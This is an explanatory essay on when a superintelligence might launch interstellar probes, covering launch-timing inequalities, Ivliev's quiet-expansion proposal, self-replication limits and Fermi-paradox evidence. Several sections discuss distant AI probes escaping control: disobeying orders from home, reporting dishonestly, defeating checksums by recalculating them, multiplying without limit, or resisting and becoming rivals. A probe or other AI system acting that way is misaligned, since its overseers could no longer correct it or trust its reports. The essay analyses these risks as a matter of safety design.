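*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, a critic of aestivation, examines what happens when stars belong to whoever gets there first. Settlers at each stop have to decide how long to stay, how much of the local material to use for launching the next ships and how fast to send them. Some will move on sooner and faster than others. After many stops, the settlers at the frontier are mostly descendants of those who moved fastest, even if nearly everyone at the start preferred to take their time.

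This race can use up much of what the settlers are racing for. Suppose two equally matched groups want a star worth 100 units. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so each would be willing to spend up to 50 units to get there first. If both spend that much, together they use up as much as the star is worth.

Close to the speed of light, going slightly faster takes much more energy. A probe at 99% of light speed carries about nine times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as one at 80%, but its trip is only 19% shorter. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes about three and a half times as much energy and shortens the trip by less than 1%. A singleton would rarely find this worthwhile, but groups racing for a star might, because the one that arrives second may get nothing.

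How much a civilisation loses by starting late also depends on how far away its rival is. Suppose two civilisations 1,000 light-years apart both expand at nearly light speed. If they start together, they meet halfway. If one starts a year late, the meeting point moves half a light-year closer to it, so it loses 0.1% of its reach in that direction. If the rival is a million light-years away, the same delay reduces its reach by only one part in a million. A superintelligence with a nearby rival would therefore have a reason to hurry, while one with no rival nearer than a distant galaxy could take centuries to prepare.

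A singleton could still start a race among its own probes if it let each one keep whatever it reached. It could avoid this by dividing up the stars before the first launch, but this would work only if the probes respected the division once they were too far away to supervise.

### A rule for when to leave

The gains and losses fit into one comparison. Let p be the chance that expansion succeeds if the superintelligence launches now, and let p′ be the amount by which another year of preparation would raise that chance. It should keep waiting as long as

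p′/p > ℓ + h + r

Here ℓ is the share of resources lost each year as galaxies recede and stars burn, h is the yearly chance that a danger at home destroys the superintelligence before it launches, and r is the share of resources it expects rivals to take each year.

The left side is a proportion because the same increase in the chance of success matters more to an agent with poor prospects. Raising that chance from 50% to 51% increases the expected result by 2%, while raising it from 98% to 99% increases it by about 1%. On the right side, h should include only local dangers, because leaving sooner does not protect against common-cause ones.

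Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of failing permanently, and every century of preparation halves that chance. The first year of preparation then raises the chance of success by about 0.17% in relative terms. If there are no rivals, and receding galaxies and dangers at home together reduce the expected value of launching by one part in a billion a year, the superintelligence should prepare for about 2,040 years. By then the chance of failure has fallen to about one in 7 million, and another year of preparation would lose more than it gained.

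If there is also a rival with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of taking everything, the best wait falls to about 380 years, when the chance of failure is still 1.4%. Counting the risk from the rival, the superintelligence then has a 95% chance of success. Launching immediately would give it an 80% chance, and keeping to the original plan of 2,040 years about 82%. Some preparation is therefore worthwhile unless the rival's yearly chance is higher than about 0.17%, the gain from the first year of preparation.

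The rival may be making the same calculation. If it sees the superintelligence preparing to leave early, it has a reason to leave even earlier, which raises r for the superintelligence and shortens its wait again. Both may end up launching probes before they trust them. A binding agreement to wait would leave both better off, but across interstellar distances each would learn of a breach years too late.

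### What impatience does to the rule

An agent that values later benefits less than earlier ones has to add its yearly discount rate to the right side of the comparison. The table gives the best wait in both cases.

| Yearly discount | Best wait without a rival | Best wait with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,040 years | 381 years |
| 0.01% | 381 years | 283 years |
| 0.1% | 67 years | 55 years |
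| 1% | Launch now | Launch now |

A discount of 0.01% a year shortens the wait as much as the rival does, because each reduces the value of a later launch by one part in 10,000 for every year of delay. The higher the discount, the less difference the rival makes. An agent that discounts by 1% a year should launch immediately with or without the rival and accept a 20% chance of failure, provided the launch is worth making.

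Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilisations to discount the future very little. One common reason to discount is that the agent may not survive to enjoy a later benefit, but a civilisation that has dealt with most dangers faces less of that risk. The comparison above already includes this risk in h, so a superintelligence that also discounted for it would count it twice. An agent that dislikes waiting could switch itself off in the meantime, but galaxies would still recede and rivals could still arrive.

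A year-by-year comparison can also end the wait too soon. Suppose that preparation achieves nothing for 50 years, and then a new shield cuts the chance of failure from 20% to 1%. In the first year p′ is zero, so a superintelligence that looked only one year ahead would leave at once. Over the full 50 years, its chance of success rises from 80% to 99%, a relative gain of almost a quarter, while the rival has only a 0.5% chance of taking everything. The superintelligence should compare whole plans, including those whose gains come late, which requires estimating how long research will take before anyone has done it.

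## Sending small probes while most activity stays home

A superintelligence can also consider a mixed plan, sending out a few light probes while it continues to improve its home system. Ivliev argues for this plan in his June 2026 preprint and calls it quiet expansion. The paper is conceptual and relies on rough estimates, but it is the most complete defence of the idea.

### What Ivliev proposes

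Ivliev's argument applies to any civilisation past a threshold he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, where machines can run and extend industry away from the home planet without living crews or regular supplies. This requires AI that can plan over long periods, robots that build and repair, and ways to use local materials. The civilisation must also be able to make at least some critical components in space, keep computers working for centuries and launch probes with a reasonable chance of reaching another star. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold, which is far below the physical limits of computing. A civilisation that reaches it can launch probes, but launching may still be unsafe.

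At 1% of light speed, a 10-kilogram probe has 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre in space near the Earth in about nine hours. Sending one probe to each of the roughly 10,000 systems within 100 light-years would take 4.5 × 10^17 joules, which the Sun emits in about a billionth of a second. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered fleet would take three trillion times as much energy. Ivliev leaves out braking, but a rocket with an exhaust speed of 1% of light speed could stop the probe with 17 kilograms of fuel. Launching that extra mass would less than triple the energy needed.

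The probe's mass is much more doubtful. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimated that a payload with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in 2050 to 2060. A superintelligence could probably build far lighter computers, but a probe that copies itself also needs a factory. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, notes that a NASA study from 1980 assumed a factory able to make 90 to 96% of its own parts. The rest would come from home, including the parts that are hardest to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. He doubts that engineers could fit a chip factory into a seed of 500 kilograms, or even 100 tons. He adds that there is almost no evidence of machines lasting more than about 50 years in space, while the slowest of Ivliev's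 first probes would fly for 10,000 years.

Marinko accepts that physics allows such a machine. His readers point out that living cells already copy themselves and that some asteroids contain metallic iron and carbon compounds. A superintelligence might solve these problems, but Ivliev's kinetic energy calculation doesn't show that it could do so with a 10-kilogram machine.

Ivliev gives six reasons for sending probes: insurance against losing the home system, preserving knowledge, preserving life, observing other planets, backing up computation and keeping options open. These goals require different machines. A sealed archive could preserve knowledge and genomes, and 10 kilograms might be enough for it. Observation requires instruments and a transmitter. If a disaster destroyed the home system, an archive on a comet would be useless until something read it and started building, so insurance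 against that loss requires a factory.

Ivliev says he needs only limited copying. But if the two or three machines that each probe builds made no copies of their own, 10,000 probes would lead to at most 40,000 sites. Reaching his million to a billion sites takes about 4 to 16 generations of copying. The probes are therefore self-replicating, and their growth stays bounded only if something reliably stops them.

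### When a backup is worth the risk

Ivliev expresses his case for backups as an inequality:

pV > c

Here p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation with only one site, V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy budget that the programme uses. Ivliev concludes that, because c is so small, a cautious civilisation would favour sending backups as long as it faces some risk and has some concern for the future.

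As written, the two sides have different units, because V is a value and c is a share of energy. The superintelligence can compare them by measuring gains and losses over the same period, as shares of everything it hopes to achieve. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the home system in the next million years, and a working backup would save everything of value. Launching the first 10,000 probes takes less than one part in 10^22 of the sunlight available in that time. Even if the share of value lost by launching them were a billion times larger than that, Ivliev would be right that they were worth sending.

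But he leaves out the harm that the probes might do. One might lead an enemy back to the home system, for example, or start copying without limit. Let b be the chance that at least one backup works, q the chance that the programme causes a disaster, and L the share of total value lost if it does. With p now covering the same period as the costs, and V set to 1, the condition becomes

pb > c + qL

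If the disaster would destroy everything, L is 1. Because c is tiny, the programme is then worthwhile only if q is smaller than pb. The table keeps p at one in 1,000 and assumes that each site has a 10% chance of working as a backup and an independent chance of causing the disaster.

| Sites | Chance that at least one backup works | Highest acceptable chance of disaster per site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 15,000 |
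| 50 | 99.5% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 1 in 1 trillion |

Fifty sites provide nearly all the insurance. A 51st would be worth adding only if its chance of causing a disaster was below about one in 2 million. Keeping the number small wouldn't protect against a flaw in the design they share. A one in 1,000 chance that such a flaw ruined everything would cancel the benefit.

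This also weakens Ivliev's reply to those who would put every resource into computing at home. He says they must assume either that no local catastrophe can happen or that the long-term future has no value. But they could instead believe that sending probes is more dangerous than staying in one place.

The condition also doesn't determine when to launch. A one-in-1,000 risk spread evenly over a million years is one in a billion a year, so delaying by a century adds a risk of one in 10 million. If a century of testing cut the programme's chance of disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000, it would remove 500 times as much risk as the delay added.

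### Spreading first and deciding later

A superintelligence might delay expanding because it hasn't decided what to do with other stars, but Carl Shulman (2012) argues on his blog *Reflective Disequilibrium* that it can claim them first and decide later. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. One might expect the Locusts to win nearly everything, as the fastest settlers do in Hanson's race for unclaimed stars.

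Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast as the Locusts if they wait until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies before using resources for anything else. Their probes already have to carry a huge amount of information about navigation and manufacturing. Instructions for what to do after the expansion might add one part in a billion to that and slow the probes by perhaps one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts. The difference would eventually matter over an unlimited distance, but the expansion of space limits how far the probes can travel. Shulman's numbers are guesses, but even if the speed penalty were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light-years behind.

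Shulman suggests that the probes could be required to obey "further orders traveling behind the frontier". A superintelligence that is still improving itself could therefore launch them before it has worked out what it wants, and leave that decision to its wiser successor. It would still have to settle before launch whether the probes were safe, whether they would copy themselves correctly and whether they would obey the later orders.

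In a comment on the post, Hanson said the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience. This is a fair answer if the programming works, but the superintelligence has to get the programming right before the first launch.

The faster a probe travels, the longer new orders take to reach it, which makes them less useful. Suppose the superintelligence sends new orders 100 years after launching a probe that flies without stopping. At 10% of light speed, the probe receives them 111 years after launch, when it is 11 light-years away. At 99% of light speed, it receives them 10,000 years after launch. A probe that stops to build copies receives them sooner, but it may already have launched the next generation by then. A singleton with no rivals can avoid much of this problem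 by sending slow probes, while one in Shulman's race may have to give up some control to keep its share.

### Updating probes after launch

Because of light lag, the AI on a flight to Alpha Centauri would have to handle maintenance, upgrades and unexpected faults itself, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018). But the superintelligence at home could still send the probe better software as it learned more.

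The home system could update a distant probe's software much more easily than it could check the result. Suppose a probe 10 light-years away has a 10-centimetre mirror and a one-watt laser, while the home system has a mirror of one square kilometre and a one-megawatt laser. Both lasers have a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre. With perfect aim, about 4 million photons a second from home would reach the probe's mirror, but only about four a second from the probe would reach home. At one bit per photon, home could send a trillion bits of new software in about three days, while the probe would need more than 7,000 years to send the same amount back.

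*Relaying Swarms of Low-Mass Interstellar Probes* (2020) also treats returning data as a challenge for light probes. It compares direct transmission with relaying the data along a chain of evenly spaced probes. A chain could help the superintelligence check its distant machines, but any probe in it could alter the messages. A distant machine could instead send a fingerprint of its software, which takes very few bits, but an enemy who controlled the machine could send the expected fingerprint.

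New software also has to run on old hardware, so the probe needs a working receiver, spare memory and a processor that can run programs written after launch. It can keep its original software in a separate memory in case an update fails. But if an update needs a thousand times more computing power, the probe has to build new computers after it arrives. That requires a chip factory, which Marinko doubts the probe could carry. Updates also can't replace a broken bearing or repair a failed receiver. A superintelligence that expects to improve its probes after launch may therefore have to send heavier ones.

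An enemy could send forged orders over the same channel. To guard against this, home and the probe could share a secret list of random numbers. Home would use each number once to calculate a tag for a message, and the probe would reject any message with the wrong tag. If done properly, this leaves even a much more intelligent forger with little choice but to guess, and a guess has almost no chance of matching a 128-bit tag. Each probe would need its own list, because an enemy that captured a probe could read the numbers in its memory.

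The tags don't help if an enemy takes over the home system, because the enemy then has every list and may gain any control that home kept over its backups. A danger that would otherwise have destroyed one site could then reach every site that obeys home. The probes could require several sites to agree before accepting an update, but this would slow down urgent repairs. If they accepted only orders to shut down, the enemy could still switch off every backup.

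*To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes that self-replicating machines on the Moon have fixed neural-network weights, so that they can't learn as they work, and send no transmissions to each other. These measures would make a probe more predictable and harder to take over, but would also prevent many of the updates that Shulman's plan might need.

### Small probes can do lasting harm

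The cautious objection to quiet expansion is that if a self-replicating probe has a dangerous flaw, its descendants may spread the flaw through the Galaxy. The probe's small launch mass is therefore a poor guide to the damage it could cause.

Ivliev accepts that uncontrolled replication is dangerous and recommends bounded replication. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, describes one way to do this. Each machine's memory ends in a row of blank cells. Before making a copy, the machine physically removes one cell, and the copy inherits the shorter row. Copying stops when no cells are left. If each machine makes two copies per generation, the population triples every generation and reaches about 1.6 million after 13. With a row of 24 cells, the same formula gives 282 billion machines (Ellery gives 424 billion), or roughly one for every star in the Galaxy.

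A machine that makes two copies per generation needs a second counter to stop it making a third. Ellery warns that if this counter fails, the machines could multiply without limit, like cancer cells. As a last safeguard, if a machine started a third copy, a virus stored in its memory would disable its neural networks. Controllers at home could stop replicators on the Moon by withholding materials they can't find there, but that wouldn't work for probes at another star.

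Engineers could also check each copy before it starts working. Wiley reports that Tipler suggested a simple checksum, a number calculated from the whole program, might be enough to stop a mutated probe from operating. This could catch accidental copying errors, but not a mistake in the original design or a deliberate change by an intelligent probe that could also recalculate the number.

If faulty probes get through, a signal to shut them down may only partly work. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, say that after a mutation, the signal might raise a probe's death rate without disabling it at once. Suppose each rogue probe makes three copies before it wears out. If the signal stops 60% of the copies, an average of 1.2 remain and the population keeps growing. If it stops 70%, 0.9 remain and the rogues eventually die out. Nicholson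 and Forgan point out that rogue probes would struggle to catch normal ones that fly equally fast, but that wouldn't protect the home system, which can't move away.

Copying errors might eventually end the expansion without any intervention. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that designers would sacrifice some accuracy to make probes copy themselves faster, and that errors would then build up until copying failed. A superintelligence shouldn't rely on this as a safeguard, because the errors might disable the limits on copying before they disabled the copying machinery.

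A probe that can't copy itself may still reveal its makers. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* cites estimates for advanced starships: observers could detect visible light from an antimatter engine about 100 light-years away, and radio waves from magnetic braking about 1,000 light-years away. A 10-kilogram probe would be much fainter. If its radio signal were a millionth as strong, observers could detect it only within about one light-year, but anyone at its destination would still be close enough.

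*Xenology* argues that probes are safer than radio beacons because a probe can contact another civilisation without revealing where it came from. This works only if the probe conceals its route, since an observer who saw it arrive could trace its path backwards. If the observer captured the probe, its star maps or the direction of its antenna might reveal the home system, and ordering it to self-destruct afterwards wouldn't help.

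### Which probes to send first

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* warns that self-replication alone is a poor measure of risk. The risk depends more on what a machine could build after it stopped obeying. A machine that can copy itself only from parts supplied from home may be quite safe, while a single probe with a powerful mind and general-purpose tools could do great harm even if it had never copied itself.

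| Type of probe | Main use | What home can still change | Harm that may be permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout that flies past | Observation | Its software, while the receiver works | Reveals the home system |
| Sealed archive | Preserves knowledge | Nothing | Gives knowledge to an enemy |
| Factory with a fixed supply of chips | Builds a limited number of machines | Its software and building plans | An enemy captures or redirects the factory |
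| Replicator with a copy limit | Reaches many systems | It may obey an order to stop | Runaway copying if the limit fails |
| Full settlement | Can rebuild a lost civilisation | Very little if it resists | Becomes a rival |

One of Marinko's readers suggests a factory ship that travels from star to star, building non-replicating probes until it runs out of the parts it can't make, such as chips. This turns Marinko's objection into a safety measure, because a ship carrying 100 sets of chips could build at most 100 working probes, even if a fault wiped out its software counter. The limit would disappear if the ship's mind were capable enough to invent a way of making chips.

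A superintelligence exploring its neighbourhood may not need self-replicating probes. Valdes and Freitas, in *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, find such probes superior for searches of more than 1,000 stars at distances beyond 100 light-years. To explore a few hundred nearby systems, a superintelligence could build every probe at home and avoid the risk of runaway copying.

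If the superintelligence later wanted to go farther, it could use probes that copied themselves slowly. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) sketches a design that takes about 1,000 years per generation. For sites within 500 light-years, the superintelligence could receive a report of a fault at home and send back an order before the next generation was finished, provided the faulty probe reported honestly and still obeyed.

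Scouts couldn't serve as a backup for the superintelligence because they couldn't rebuild anything. It could put its first backup factory among the comets, a tenth of a light-year from the Sun. At that distance, the factory could survive many accidents in the inner system, and an order from home would arrive in about five weeks. A nearby supernova could still destroy it, but the superintelligence could watch how a distant factory behaved before sending one to another star.

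## What the absence of visible expansion shows

If superintelligences had arisen around other stars and left home early, astronomers might by now see what they had built. Astronomers have found nothing so far. This could mean that superintelligences stay home, but it could also mean that none arose near us, that they expanded in ways telescopes can't detect, or that their probes are still on the way.

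### How much silence counts for

An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first. Suppose it is equally likely that all superintelligences stay home or that all of them expand, and there is a 10% chance that one arose in the Galaxy early enough to reach us. We would then be certain to see no expansion if they stay home, and 90% likely to see none if they expand, because probably none arose in time. Seeing no expansion therefore raises the probability that they stay home only from 50% to about 53%, and lowers the probability that one arose in time from 10% to about 5%.

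The table repeats the calculation for other starting estimates. The last column assumes that astronomers would have noticed an expansion only half the time.

| Chance that a superintelligence arose early enough | Probability of staying home, if we would certainly notice expansion | The same, if we would notice half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| 10% | 53% | 51% |
| 50% | 67% | 57% |
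| 90% | 91% | 65% |

To count the absence of visible expansion as strong evidence that superintelligences stay home, one must already believe that they are common and that their expansion would be easy to see. The first belief is doubtful. Ivliev cites Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who argue that biologists know too little about the origins of life and intelligence to rule out the possibility that we are alone in the observable universe.

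If we see no visible expansion, the number of superintelligences multiplied by the share that expand visibly must be small. If one arises in the Galaxy on average and always expands visibly, the chance of seeing no expansion is about 37%. The chance is the same if a hundred arise on average and each has a 1% chance of expanding visibly. Astronomers who see no expansion therefore can't tell these cases apart, even though any given superintelligence would be certain to leave home in the first and very likely to stay in the second.

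The absence of visible expansion is even weaker evidence about how long a superintelligence should wait. Suppose superintelligences have arisen at a steady rate over the past 5 billion years, and their probes take 10 million years to cross the Galaxy. If they all launched immediately, at most 0.2% of them would have arisen too recently for their probes to have reached us. If they all waited a million years first, the figure would be 0.22%, so a superintelligence couldn't tell from an empty sky whether others had left at once or spent a million years preparing. They would have to wait about 2.5 billion years for the figure to reach half.

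### Looking for heat from other galaxies

A civilisation that uses starlight has to release the energy as heat. If it used most of the light in its galaxy, the galaxy would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the mid-infrared, at wavelengths roughly 10 to 40 times longer than visible light. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports a search for such galaxies in data from the WISE satellite, which had mapped the whole sky in the infrared.

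Researchers using data from the WISE infrared telescope started with about 203,000 sources that looked too wide to be single stars. After removing crowded regions, image faults and objects with the colours of stars, they inspected nearly 76,000 by eye and catalogued the 563 reddest. WISE could resolve about 100,000 galaxies, and none of them converted more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared to be converting more than half of their starlight into heat, but dust warmed by young stars also makes galaxies bright in the infrared. One of the fifty is Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of such dust.

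A search that finds nothing still limits how common its target can be. If a fraction f of galaxies had the feature being sought, the chance of finding none among N would be about e^(-fN), which falls to 5% when fN is 3, so the true fraction is probably below 3/N. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses this rule for a sample of nearby galaxies. Applied to Griffith and colleagues' search, the rule implies that fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 converts more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat.

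*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) describes a larger search by the astronomer Brian Lacki of about 3 million galaxies, including those like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light-years. He found nothing and concluded that civilisations using a whole galaxy's energy effectively don't exist in the observable universe. But his limits apply only to galaxies completely enclosed by very cold structures. Both searches would have missed a civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light.

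Radio observations lead to a similar conclusion. According to *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025), at most about one in a million moderately large galaxies can contain civilisations whose combined radio output rivals the power of a whole galaxy. This limit does not apply to civilisations that make little use of radio.

The 3/N rule also assumes that each galaxy is a separate test, which may be wrong for superintelligences. Olson argues that a civilisation able to take over one galaxy could probably reach the next, so altered galaxies should lie together in expanding regions. If such a region is typically a billion light-years wide, the 100,000 galaxies nearest to us are closer to one test than to 100,000. The absence of altered galaxies among them shows that no such region includes our neighbourhood, but is much weaker evidence about the rest of the universe.

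Searches can also rule out some civilisations that expand and then use very little energy. Sandberg and colleagues, who suggest that civilisations may be saving their resources for a colder universe, calculated how much energy it would take to stop two galaxies from colliding and flinging matter into space. Even an ideal engine would consume 3.5% of a galaxy's mass. Spread over a billion years, that would release as much power as 500 trillion Suns, more than 10,000 times the light of the Milky Way. Nobody has seen such a release, so civilisations that want to save as much mass as possible are either rare or far away. A civilisation that cared only about ordinary matter would have no reason to move galaxies, because doing so would use up nearly all of that matter.

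*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that the failure to find galaxies dimmed by alien structures points towards galactic civilisations concentrating their activity instead of spreading it out. But that failure fits equally well with there being no such civilisations. A galaxy search also can't detect civilisations that stay home. If a million of them each enclosed one star in a galaxy of 100 billion Sun-like stars, they would absorb only 0.001% of its light.

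### Looking for developed home systems

Searching individual stars is a better test of whether a superintelligence stayed home, because one that rebuilt its planets into computers and ran them on starlight would change how its star looks. A Dyson sphere (a swarm or a solid shell) should dim its star and add an infrared glow. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years for that glow and announced seven candidates in 2024. All were M dwarfs (small red stars), and the infrared glow made up roughly 7 to 17% of their total light.

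Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars, and three similar ones with weaker signals, in *Project Hephaistos*. The stars' masses, sizes and surface gravities were ordinary. Young stars often glow in the infrared because they are still surrounded by dust discs, but the stars whose spectra the team analysed showed no clear signs of youth. The infrared signals therefore had no obvious explanation within the systems themselves.

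The explanation now appears to be galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs together objects within about 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a dusty galaxy next to a star can look like warm structures around it. *Project Hephaistos – IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports James Webb Space Telescope images of two of the candidates, D and E. In each image, a galaxy lies about one arcsecond from the star and produces nearly all the light at the longest wavelength photographed. A Dyson sphere with the predicted temperature would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, too small for the telescope to separate from the star.

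Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the others with existing data. They compared each star's position with the centre of its infrared glow and searched deeper images for anything nearby.

| Candidate | Evidence for a background galaxy |
|---|---|
| D and E | The Webb telescope shows one beside each star |
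| G | Radio telescopes found an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star |
| B and C | Strong: a radio source at B, a faint neighbour at C |
| A | Suggestive: a radio source nearby |
| F, H and J | Marginal |
| I | No obvious sign |

Candidate I isn't much of a mystery, because D had also passed this check before the Webb telescope revealed its galaxy.

The original team had expected few such coincidences. They estimated that about 12 stars in a million have a suitable galaxy close enough to cause confusion. Applied to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, this rate predicts two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detected at these wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared light. For all 5 million stars, the same rate predicts about 60 cases, though other checks would have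 removed many of them.

If the search could have detected every developed home system in its sample and none of the candidates is real, fewer than about one star in 1.7 million has such a system. But the search covered only 5 million stars, or about one in 40,000 if the Galaxy contains 200 billion, so more than 100,000 such systems could still exist elsewhere in it. The search could also miss a swarm that used only a little of its star's light, or one whose outer surface was too cold for WISE to detect.

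The result therefore counts slightly against one version of staying home, in which many superintelligences near us have turned their planetary systems into computers that use much of their stars' light. It doesn't count against a superintelligence that stays home and uses little of its star's light.

### Looking for small artefacts near the Sun

Alien machines in the Solar System would be more direct evidence of expansion. Ivliev argues that if even one old civilisation within reach had developed the industry to send small, quiet probes, some of those probes should be here or around nearby stars. He takes their absence as a sign that no such civilisation arose in the part of the Galaxy from which probes could have reached us, rather than that such civilisations stay home.

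His argument depends on someone having looked for probes. Survey telescopes can detect a dark asteroid a few hundred metres across in the middle of the asteroid belt, but a probe one metre across at the same distance would reflect less than a ten-thousandth as much light. Beyond Neptune, even the best surveys miss most objects smaller than tens of kilometres across. Orbiters have photographed most of the Moon in enough detail to show a machine the size of a car, but one of Ivliev's 10-kilogram probes could look like a rock, and a few centimetres of dust would hide it completely.

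If astronomers had only a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a probe that was here, their failure to find one would raise the probability that there was none from 50% to just over 50%. There is much better evidence against visitors who wanted raw material. The machines Armstrong and Sandberg describe would take Mercury apart in about three decades, but Mercury is intact, and the asteroids show no sign of large-scale mining. Settlers who wanted as much matter as possible have therefore probably never been here, though scouts may have been.

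### One exception is enough

Staying home can explain the absence of visible expansion only if nearly every civilisation does it. If each of ten superintelligences independently has a 99% chance of never expanding, the chance that all ten stay home is 90%. For a hundred it is 37%, and for a thousand it is about one in 23,000. For there to be even a 50% chance that all thousand stay home, each would need a 99.93% chance of doing so.

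Sandberg and colleagues concede that this objection applies to their own hypothesis. They write that "it only takes one unusual civilization (or group within it)" to make such an explanation fail. Even if the same choice were rational for every civilisation, some might not act rationally. They add that civilisations content to wait at home can't explain the silence, because impatient ones could exist alongside them. The exception could even arise by accident, as a carelessly designed superintelligence like Olson's.

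However, this objection is about the whole Galaxy and is little help in deciding what any one superintelligence should do. If 99% of them had good reasons to stay home, a newly arisen one would probably have good reasons too, even if the other 1% had filled the Galaxy with machines. The objection weakens the absence of visible expansion as evidence for staying home, but it doesn't show that leaving is wise.

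### Expansion that leaves gaps

Civilisations might also expand without filling the Galaxy. In 1993 Geoffrey Landis, a NASA scientist, proposed modelling settlement as percolation, the way water seeps through porous rock. If too few pores connect, the water stops after a short distance. As Ivliev summarises the model, ships have a limited range and some settlements choose not to send any, so expansion may stop or go around whole regions.

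Suppose each settlement has five new stars within range, and each star has a 15% chance of becoming a settlement that expands to all its neighbours. An expanding settlement then produces an average of 0.75 more expanding settlements, so the process dies out, typically after reaching a few dozen stars or fewer. At 25% the average is 1.25, and expansion has a good chance of continuing indefinitely, though it can still leave gaps. If half of all settlements never expand, a star with five settled neighbours has about a 3% chance of never receiving a ship from any of them.

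Gaps can also persist because settlements die out. Suppose a settlement lasts a million years on average and sends ships to two stars before it dies. Once half of the suitable systems are occupied, half of the ships find their destination taken, so each settlement founds one new settlement on average and the occupied share stays at one half. ESA's *Investigating Fermi paradox* (2025) reports that simulations can reach a similar steady state, with populated clusters and empty regions, and that the Earth may lie in an empty one. It adds that nobody has yet modelled the real network of stars and planets in detail, or how settlements might compete and cooperate.

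These models suit people better than machines. One obstacle in the 2019 simulations that Williams describes is that a planet with its own life may be unfit for settlers, but a machine that builds with asteroids doesn't need a habitable planet. A probe with a range of 100 light-years would have about 10,700 stars to choose from instead of five, so expansion would die out only if fewer than about one settlement in 10,000 continued expanding. Neighbouring stars also drift past one another by about a light-year every 10,000 years, bringing new stars within range. A superintelligence that can repair itself may also have no reason to die out after a million years.

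Percolation best explains the silence if travel is hard and settlements are short-lived. It doesn't support the view that a superintelligence would stay near home, because anyone in an unsettled gap would see an empty neighbourhood even while others were settling the rest of the Galaxy.

### Would they all reach the same conclusion?

The one-exception calculation treats every superintelligence's choice as independent, but highly capable minds that know the same physics might reason alike. If there is a 50% chance that some argument against expanding convinces all of them, the chance of seeing no expansion is at least 50%, whether there are ten superintelligences or a billion. Vallstrom makes an argument of this kind. He expects advanced AIs everywhere to find that more resources bring them little benefit.

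The absence of visible expansion could help a superintelligence decide whether to expand only if others had existed and stayed home. If a thousand others had all stayed, they had probably discovered a reason that it hadn't yet thought of, and it would be wise to look for that reason before launching anything. But it would first need evidence that the others had existed, perhaps their abandoned machines or developed home systems.

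Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that minds that agree about physics may still have different goals, so an argument for staying home has to work for almost any goal to persuade them all. An argument that launching is likely to destroy whoever tries it would meet that requirement, unlike one that depends on diminishing returns.

An old civilisation could also enforce restraint by using guard machines, which Sandberg and colleagues describe, to stop every launch in its territory. To anyone living there, it would look as if every civilisation had agreed to stay home. But the old civilisation must already have machines throughout the region. If this explains the silence, at least one civilisation didn't stay home, and a newcomer's first launch could be dangerous.

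In Scientific American in 2024, Martin Rees and Mario Livio gave a reason for restraint close to Ćirković's. They argued that most aliens may be machines, which design their successors instead of evolving by natural selection and so need not be aggressive or want to expand.

The reply to Ćirković, that natural selection could start again among machines that copy themselves, applies here too. This would be hard to prevent across a whole galaxy, because signals limited to the speed of light would take too long to keep the machines identical, and each machine would have to adapt to local materials.

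This reply doesn't apply to a superintelligence that makes no copies, or one that corrects copying errors well enough. But selection still matters when comparing civilisations, because those that stay home occupy one system each, while a single one that leaves and copies itself may occupy billions. Rees and Livio may well be right that machines need not expand, but this explains the absence of visible expansion only if almost none do.

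### Why observers might see an empty sky anyway

An empty sky may also be misleading because of a selection effect, a bias caused by how an observation comes about. If settlers had taken over the Solar System a billion years ago, humans would probably never have evolved. Anyone who asks why their sky is empty must therefore live somewhere that settlers haven't taken, even if settlers control most of the universe.

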